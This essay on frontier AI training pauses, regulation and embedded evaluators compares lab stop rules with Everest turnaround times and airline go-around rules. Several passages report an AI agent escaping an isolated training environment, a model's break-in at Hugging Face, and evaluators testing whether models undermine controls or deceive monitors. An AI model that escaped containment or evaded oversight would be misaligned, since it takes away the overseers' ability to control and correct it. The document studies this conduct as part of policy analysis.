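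Anthropic probably wasn't copying OpenAI's training pause. OpenAI did not disclose its two-week pause until 18 August, and Anthropic had stopped by about 10 August if "several weeks" means at least three. The two close rivals therefore seem to have stopped some training in the same summer without an agreement, although each may have known more about the other's plans than the public did.

### What Anthropic put off in November

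Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the second pause on 30 November, and news reports disagreed about whether it applied to releases or training. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying the release of its latest model by six weeks. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in releases, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay to training.

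In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had also held back releases, but Amodei described that pause separately, and the six-week figure applies only to pretraining.

| Step | Stated length | Stated purpose |
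|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Improve the security of its weights and its alignment (how well it does what people intend) |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Until the filters against misuse improve | Bring the filters up to the standard that more capable models need |
| Limit internal use of one frontier model | Not given | Continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
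| Keep each new frontier model out of research on making AI more capable | 14 days after its training | Take a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI interrupted in August, comes later. Delaying pretraining costs Anthropic no sales until the next model would have been ready. The pause in releases could cost money sooner, but Amodei's wording does not make clear whether that pause was still in force on 30 November.

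Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training the next generation, and would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months dozens of technical staff had moved indefinitely from the teams that train and run its models to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them. These moves would be harder for Anthropic to reverse than a training date, so they are better evidence that it was giving something up.

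Anthropic's policy probably did not require the delay. The duties to delay in Appendix A do not apply when rivals are close and not clearly careful, and Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Anthropic may have been approaching the capability level at which those duties begin. In early November METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR thought help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic's policy also refers to a doubling, but from a different baseline. The November delay therefore resembles Russell Brice's 2012 cancellation in that neither followed a limit set in advance.

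### The 14-day waiting period

The waiting period is the only one of the four steps that commits Anthropic to a future stop. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models helps to build a better one.

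This is the kind of compulsory delay that Schelling found most often in law. It doesn't forbid anything permanently, so a lab gives up relatively little by keeping to it. It could also give staff two weeks to find a fault in a model before that model influences its successor.

Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it calls the arrangement an experiment, so it can end the arrangement at any time. The waiting period starts when training finishes, so it is unclear whether researchers may use partly trained versions before then. The period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors must do the same. He argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that anyone on course to destroy the world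 should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

### What one day's share price can show

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a share offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later it told its new shareholders that its next model would be late. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. They finished the day up 15.9 per cent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise suggests that investors did not strongly oppose the delay.

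But the price had swung widely since the shares were listed. They closed just above $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell below the offer price of $83, according to a Reuters report relayed in Parekh's *AI* (2026). On Friday 27 November, before Amodei's announcement, they gained 10.98 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

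Some of these gains reflect a rising market. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 2.31 per cent on the Friday, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports a rise of 1.45 per cent on the Monday. Anthropic's shares beat the index by about 8.7 percentage points on the Friday and 14.4 on the Monday, so their lead on the Friday, without the announcement, was more than half as large as on the Monday. An analyst would normally use months of prices to judge whether a one-day move was unusual, but Anthropic had only six earlier trading days.

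Investors may also have bought Anthropic shares because of rumours that the company had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. People in the industry had passed these on over the weekend. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. On 3 December the shares reached a new high while investors weighed further news about cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

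The share price gave no sign of a rush to sell after the announcement, which is some evidence against the view that shareholders will immediately punish any delay, however short. It doesn't show that they liked the delay, since the shares might have risen further without it. Nor does it show how they would react to a year-long pause, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers. Some shareholders may even have taken the announcement as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

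Investors can also press a company in ways that a day's trading doesn't show, for example by questioning its managers about sales. For now, Anthropic's position was much like Brice's when he cancelled without giving refunds. Its shareholders could not ask for the $81 billion back, though they could sell their shares.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a lab leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But a delay can set one company back a lot and still do little to postpone dangerous AI.

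The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Eli Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is probably much shorter than the delay mainly because the model assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

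The project also estimated the effect of waiting periods on two later milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
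| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping the rule throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but so far the company has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, the project assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland calls generous. He warns that the figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and the 14-day figures are probably not much more certain.

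Häggström made a simpler calculation, supposing that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and that nothing advanced during each 14-day wait. The total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant these assumptions to favour Amodei, and still thought the result hopelessly inadequate. The AI Futures figures are much lower, though they concern different milestones.

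These numbers don't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If it uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of the next model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than three days of postponement. Lifland said he was judging the pretraining delay only by how far it held back capabilities. He also considers the 14-day wait useful as practice in a method of slowing down that might later need to be much stricter.

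### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). In November he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that last belief, which is a kind of stop rule, but one triggered by the company's own opinion.

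He argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the front makes others more careful. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

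Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He believes that even the best current practices are far from adequate, and if so, the first effect outweighs the second. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence its rivals from second place. Amodei answers that the influence would be weaker, but that doesn't show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed.

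Both critics also question Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that reducing the risks that much would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that it would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei's pace makes sense if a few careful months are enough, but six weeks would make little difference if the problem takes a decade to solve.

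A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with some illustrative numbers. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80 per cent if Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the odds by 20 points. But this leaves out the chance that a lone stop would persuade others to slow down. If a joint slowdown would raise the odds to 95 per cent, and a lone stop would bring one about with probability p, stopping is better when

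0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80,

which means that p must exceed about 57 per cent. If rivals were nearly as safe as Anthropic, with a 75 per cent chance of a good outcome, p would need to exceed only 25 per cent. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in overestimating that.

### Predictable and verifiable pauses

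After the first pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan it was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents and needed to use the extra time to build them.

The second pause was only slightly more predictable. Anthropic had disclosed the summer pause after it ended, but it announced this one while it was still going on and said roughly when it might end. However, Amodei's announcement gave no measurable standard for resuming. Anthropic will start the delayed pretraining when it is satisfied, much as OpenAI decided for itself when Astra's safeguards were good enough. Rivals can't tell from either pause what would make Anthropic stop again, so they can't safely plan to stop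 at the same point.

Verification is harder still. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they never saw the original schedule. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be risking its reputation for little benefit. Those are good reasons to think the delay is real, but they depend on trusting the company and its staff.

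METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators embedded at Anthropic. They could probably see whether a large pretraining run had begun, and might be able to tell whether researchers were using a new model during its 14-day wait. Their findings would help the public only if the evaluators were free to publish them. Even then, they could confirm only what Anthropic was doing, whereas Adler had asked for pacing that covered every frontier lab.

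## Attempts to bind all AI developers to the same rule

Pacing that covers every frontier lab needs someone outside the labs to set the rule and check that labs follow it. Lab employees, OpenAI and Dario Amodei have all asked governments to take on part of that job. Existing laws mostly require labs to publish and follow their safety policies. The US government has forced a lab to withdraw models once, in June 2026, using export controls.

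### What the labs and their staff have asked for

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and staff of smaller labs such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

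As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asks for preparation. It does not call for a slowdown now, set a threshold, or put any duty on the signatories' employers. It matters mainly as evidence of what people inside the labs believe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up their view as a consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

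In September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory federal requirements on the handful of labs with the most capable systems, and for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

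They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

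A single number is easier to agree on than a judgement about danger, but perplexity has weaknesses as a trigger. Scores are comparable only if every lab tests on the same text, and the scores OpenAI published in November measure how well its models predict the company's own code. Later training can also make a model much better at a dangerous task, such as breaking into computers, without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

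The proposal also does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI argues that common rules would stop cautious labs from falling behind. As an example of how caution can set a lab back, it cites its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment.

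### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposal, published the same day, is more detailed. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and states could still pass stricter laws. The table draws on Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) and Parekh.

| Principle | What a lab would have to do | Who would check | What still needs defining |
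|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Independent evaluators or regulators, who would see the sensitive details | How much risk is too much |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to mandatory tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks | Government agencies or testers they license | When the government may block a model |
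| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access an employee has | The evaluators themselves | What happens when they find a problem |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | Presumably the embedded evaluators | Which models are significantly more capable |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back training or release at set capability thresholds until safety and security catch up | Presumably the government, through its power to block | Where the thresholds are |

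The second principle would let the government block internal training as well as releases, which makes it the strongest stop rule any lab's chief executive has proposed here. Amodei had asked for less earlier in 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that failed safety tests. A rule limited to releases would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible.

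Anthropic has also drafted a bill with a narrower power, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). Under the bill, the US Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic had not published the full draft by late October. Neely credits the company for proposing a test that a court can enforce, but thinks the bill's success will depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The word could be a serious obstacle, because a model that makes a biological attack more likely over several years may never pose an imminent risk that the department can prove.

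### Rules that an auditor could measure

The AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's delays, has proposed simpler triggers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the employees' letter, sets out four options:

1. The government temporarily forbids improving frontier models. It could enforce this by making labs spend all their computing power on serving customers.
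2. Labs must spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable.
3. Labs may use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate the risk each lab is creating, and the government sets a maximum.

The second option relies on publication for enforcement. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since much work is both. But a lab that has to share its results with every rival has little reason to use the reserved computing power for capability research.

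The third option is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period and has a similar advantage. An auditor needs to know when a model finished training and whether researchers are using it, but doesn't have to judge how dangerous it is. The labs would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, which would give outsiders time to find faults.

The fourth option comes closest to what a stop rule is for, but depends most on judgement. The project's illustrative limit is a 1 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the monthly risks were independent, the total would be

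1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 per cent.

The project chose the monthly figure to fit a total risk of about 40 per cent. It supposes that the United States could reduce the risk to that level, from 75 per cent at full speed, while staying ahead of China. It acknowledges that 40 per cent is an enormous risk to permit. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project's figures are only an example, but a government that set a common limit by what a race allows could enforce it perfectly and still leave people in great danger.

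### What existing law enforces

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act cover frontier labs. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both state laws. The code of practice in the last row is the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

| Rule | Dates | Main duty | Whether it can require a stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Only if the lab's own framework does | $1 million per violation |
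| RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Only if the lab's own framework does | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; the European Commission can fine labs since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Yes, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
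| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Set limits on acceptable risk and keep within them | Yes, for labs that sign, by limits they set themselves | None of its own |

SB 53 gives frontier safety policies some legal force, because California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A lab that did so could legally delete a pause commitment, as Anthropic deleted one from its own policy in February 2026.

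The law may even discourage strict promises, because a lab that promises to pause at a precise threshold risks a fine if it doesn't. It is hard to prove that a lab has broken a vaguer promise, such as to manage its risks appropriately. The small size of the fine limits this effect, since $1 million is a minor expense for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill with amendments that removed this stop rule and brought the bill closer to California's law.

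The EU has the strongest standing powers. A lab with €20 billion in annual sales could face a fine of €600 million, and losing access to the European market would cost it more. A lab that signs the safety chapter of the code promises not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable. However, each signatory defines what is acceptable, as with the companies' Seoul commitments, and the Commission has had the power to fine signatories for only four months. Its power to remove a model covers only the European market, so it could not directly stop a lab in California from training a model or using it in its own research.

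Two California bills may make independent checking easier. Both had passed the state legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision when OpenAI endorsed them in September. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

### Washington's actions in 2026

The federal government has acted faster than the states, but with less basis in law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of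 its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

This is strong evidence that a government can stop a frontier lab, even after it has released a model. Anthropic lost the use of its best commercial products for 19 days and could not change the rule or decide when it had done enough. But the government had published no threshold beforehand to show Anthropic or its rivals what would lead to such an order. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without seeing the rule, labs can't easily prepare for it and outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it equally.

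The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to ask for less. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. OpenAI says its evaluator programme meets the commitments it made under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) calls that claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but says the programme falls well short of what Altman promised in September. If Mowshowitz is right on both points, the accord does not require evaluators to have employee-level access.

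Congress could replace these arrangements with a law, but has done little. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, the heads of several other AI companies endorsed it within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a binding federal rule would then need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing.

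### Embedded evaluators

Any common rule requires people who can check whether a lab is following it. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to work like bank supervisors, who examine banks from the inside. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but today's evaluators enter a lab only on terms it accepts.

Anthropic pledged in September to give its embedded evaluators the same access as employees. At least one of these evaluators, METR, has been able to publish uncomfortable findings about the company. METR's report on how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up alarmed people in the field.

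Altman promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. They will publish two reports.
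- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

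Transluce has published the fullest account of its conditions, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment. But OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

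Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because Amodei's speed limit and OpenAI's duty to halt at the Critical level both concern models before release. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has agreed not to demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may also explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know when something important is missing.

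OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This is normal practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit. It is less suitable when a lab breaks a stop rule, because the public would need to know while the violation was still happening.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that OpenAI had walked back its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such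 work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has agreed in principle to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

Transluce's terms give it no power to halt training or a release, and none of the other evaluators at either company is known to have such a power. Inside OpenAI, Transluce can at most complain to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its findings uncut. This access is useful because the board can reverse the chief executive's decision to continue, but the evaluators can only inform that choice. To make them part of a common stop rule, a law would have to specify what a regulator must do when they report a breach.

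### Antitrust law

The labs might try to agree on a pause among themselves. US antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could well be one. A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

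A statute avoids most of the antitrust problem, since a lab that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals, and companies may generally lobby for a law together. Separate decisions to pause are also legal, so the two labs that stopped some training last summer faced no antitrust risk if they acted independently. OpenAI's plan to develop industry standards "with or without government support" carries more legal risk. Shared methods for monitoring models would probably be easy to defend, but it would be hard to justify an agreement on when to resume training. The antitrust objection therefore strengthens the case for legislation, although a lab could also use it as an excuse not to talk to rivals about safety at all.

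### Competition with China

A rule that binds only American labs might let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei would combine domestic limits with tighter controls on chips, blocks on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and stronger protection against theft and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, because the models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

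A waiting period could still use up a substantial part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. By the AI Futures estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead before AI research was fully automated. It could use up most of a six-month lead before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The argument that Chinese labs would slow down too is strongest if they depend heavily on American models, but nobody outside those labs knows exactly how much they do.

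Amodei's September plan therefore included safety talks with China as well as export controls. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them build trust but doesn't limit AI development in either country.

### Arbitrary state power

A government with the power to block a model could also use it to punish or favour particular companies. The June withdrawal makes this a practical concern, whatever the Commerce Department's reasons were. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secretive decisions, and in his earlier essay he proposed limiting the power to four named risks. Anthropic's draft bill would go further and leave the decision to a judge.

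The AI Futures Project proposes a different protection, rules that leave officials little discretion. If every frontier lab must spend 70 per cent of its computing power on customers, the government can't easily use the rule against one of them. A limit based on estimated risk is easier to abuse because someone has to make the estimate. But a uniform rule also slows a careful lab as much as a careless one, and gives neither a reason to choose a safer design. A legislature would have to decide whether that worries it more than abuse by officials does. After June, the labs have good reason to prefer the uniform rule.

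### Asking for rules the labs could adopt alone

Critics of the employees' letter accused the industry of seeking regulatory capture and of asking Washington to stop work that AI companies could stop on their own, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Neely raises a related concern about Anthropic's bill, that a company drafting its own rules will tend to set requirements it can meet.

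These proposals would exempt small companies, so they are hard to criticize as regulatory capture in the usual sense, where large companies win rules that burden smaller ones. Neely's version of the criticism is more persuasive, because the labs know far more than legislators about which thresholds their next models will cross.

Stanton reports that Amodei answered the charge that labs could stop by themselves by arguing that a single company that breaks ranks can endanger everyone, however safely the others operate. This is a good reason to want a law, and it explains why a lab might refuse to wait 90 days while its rivals wait none, but not why it would put off measures that would hardly weaken its competitive position. OpenAI does not need a rival's consent to let Transluce publish findings about its internal models, or to state what score a model must reach before training resumes. Anthropic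 could likewise publish the standard it will use in January to decide whether to start its delayed pretraining.

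## How enforcement, monitoring and client pressure decide whether a rule holds

Published standards for resuming work would restrain OpenAI and Anthropic only if someone acted when the companies failed to meet them. On Everest in May 1996, climbers could easily tell that the two o'clock turnaround time had passed, but both teams stayed high on the mountain.

### Eleven cases side by side

| Case | How clear the trigger was | Who observed it | Who could order the stop | What stopping cost | Who would suffer the harm | What happened |
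|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's and Fischer's teams, 1996 | An hour, but vague on Hall's team | Anyone with a watch | The two leaders | Clients' summits and future bookings | Clients and guides | Overran; five died |
| Hutchison, Taske and Kasischke, 1996 | One o'clock, as Hutchison understood it | The three clients | Each for himself | The summit, after paying up to $70,000 | Themselves | Turned back at 11.30 and survived |
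| Göran Kropp, 1996 | Lateness; perhaps no fixed hour | Kropp | Kropp | His plan to use only his own supplies | Kropp | Turned back; summit 20 days later |
| IMAX team, 1996 | None fixed; wind and crowds | The whole team | Breashears, with everyone agreeing | About two weeks | The team | Went down; summit on 23 May |
| Russell Brice, 2012 | None fixed; many measurements | Brice, his guides and Sherpas | Brice | €43,000 per client, which the clients bore | Sherpas above all | Cancelled the season |
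| Garrett Madison, 2019 | None fixed; a hanging serac | Everyone at Base Camp | Madison | The climb, then a lawsuit | Climbers and Sherpas | Cancelled |
| Icefall closing date, 2026 | A date | Everyone | The Icefall Doctors | Any summit bids still to come | Climbers and Sherpas | Ladders removed with one guide still above |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023–26 | Capability thresholds that were hard to measure | Anthropic | Anthropic's leaders | Perhaps years of lost ground | Mostly outsiders | Apparently never triggered; removed |
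| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | A written threshold, but uncertain test results | OpenAI | The chief executive; the board could reverse him | At most 27 days, and some research | Mostly outsiders | Paused, then released |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | None fixed | Anthropic | Anthropic's leaders | At least six weeks | Mostly outsiders | Still waiting in early December |
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | None published | US government | US government | 19 days without Anthropic's two best models | Mostly outsiders | Anthropic complied |

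These cases are well documented but not a representative sample, so counting the outcomes would prove little. They do cast doubt on the idea that a clear trigger makes people stop, since five of the stops followed no fixed trigger and Kropp's may not have either.

The situation of the person in charge fits the outcomes better. Breashears, Brice and Madison decided in camp, with the summit still far off. The Icefall Doctors hadn't promised anyone a summit, nor had the Commerce Department promised anyone a new model. Hall and Fischer, by contrast, would have had to turn their own clients round near the top.

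### A stop rule that airline crews usually break

Airlines have data on how often people keep a stop rule on an ordinary day, which famous cases can't show. Most airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and "go around", meaning climb away and try again, if the approach is unstable when the aircraft passes a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the ground. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up to land. Like a turnaround time, the limit is a number set in advance.

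Crews abandon the landing on only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to Blajev and Curtis (2017) in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, their final report for the Flight Safety Foundation. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) gives the same overall figure for US flights from 2015 to 2018, and 16 per cent for egregiously unstable approaches. Since 97 per cent of approaches are stable, about 300 in every 10,000 are not, and crews abandon about nine of those. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns of a rise in landings from unstable approaches but gives no compliance rate.

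The regulator also found that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. Most of these landings still go well. Suppose, for illustration, that one stable approach in 100,000 ends badly and one continued unstable approach in 1,000 does. A pilot who lands from ten unstable approaches a year would then average one bad outcome every 100 years. The regulator calls the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can take each uneventful landing as proof that the margin was wide enough. Rob Hall drew a similar lesson from getting 39 climbers to the summit.

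To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, researchers working with Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots. About half had both gone around from an unstable approach and landed from one in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall either their last go-around or their last unstable landing. This helps separate the effect of the situation from differences between cautious and bold pilots, though people may play down a risk after taking it.

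On a six-point scale, pilots recalling a go-around rated the risk of the approach 4.2 on average, while those recalling a landing rated it 2.4. The pilots who landed mostly hadn't seen a serious risk, so they weren't deciding to accept one. The Aeronautical Journal's *Why pilots sometimes persist when it’s safer to stop* (2026) describes a related tendency called cognitive lockup, in which people stay engaged with their current task instead of switching to a more urgent one.

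Peers seem to help people follow a stopping rule, as they did when three of Hall's clients turned back together. Among pilots who described a go-around (an abandoned landing), 56 per cent remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who described a landing.

### Why the flight recorders don't enforce the rule

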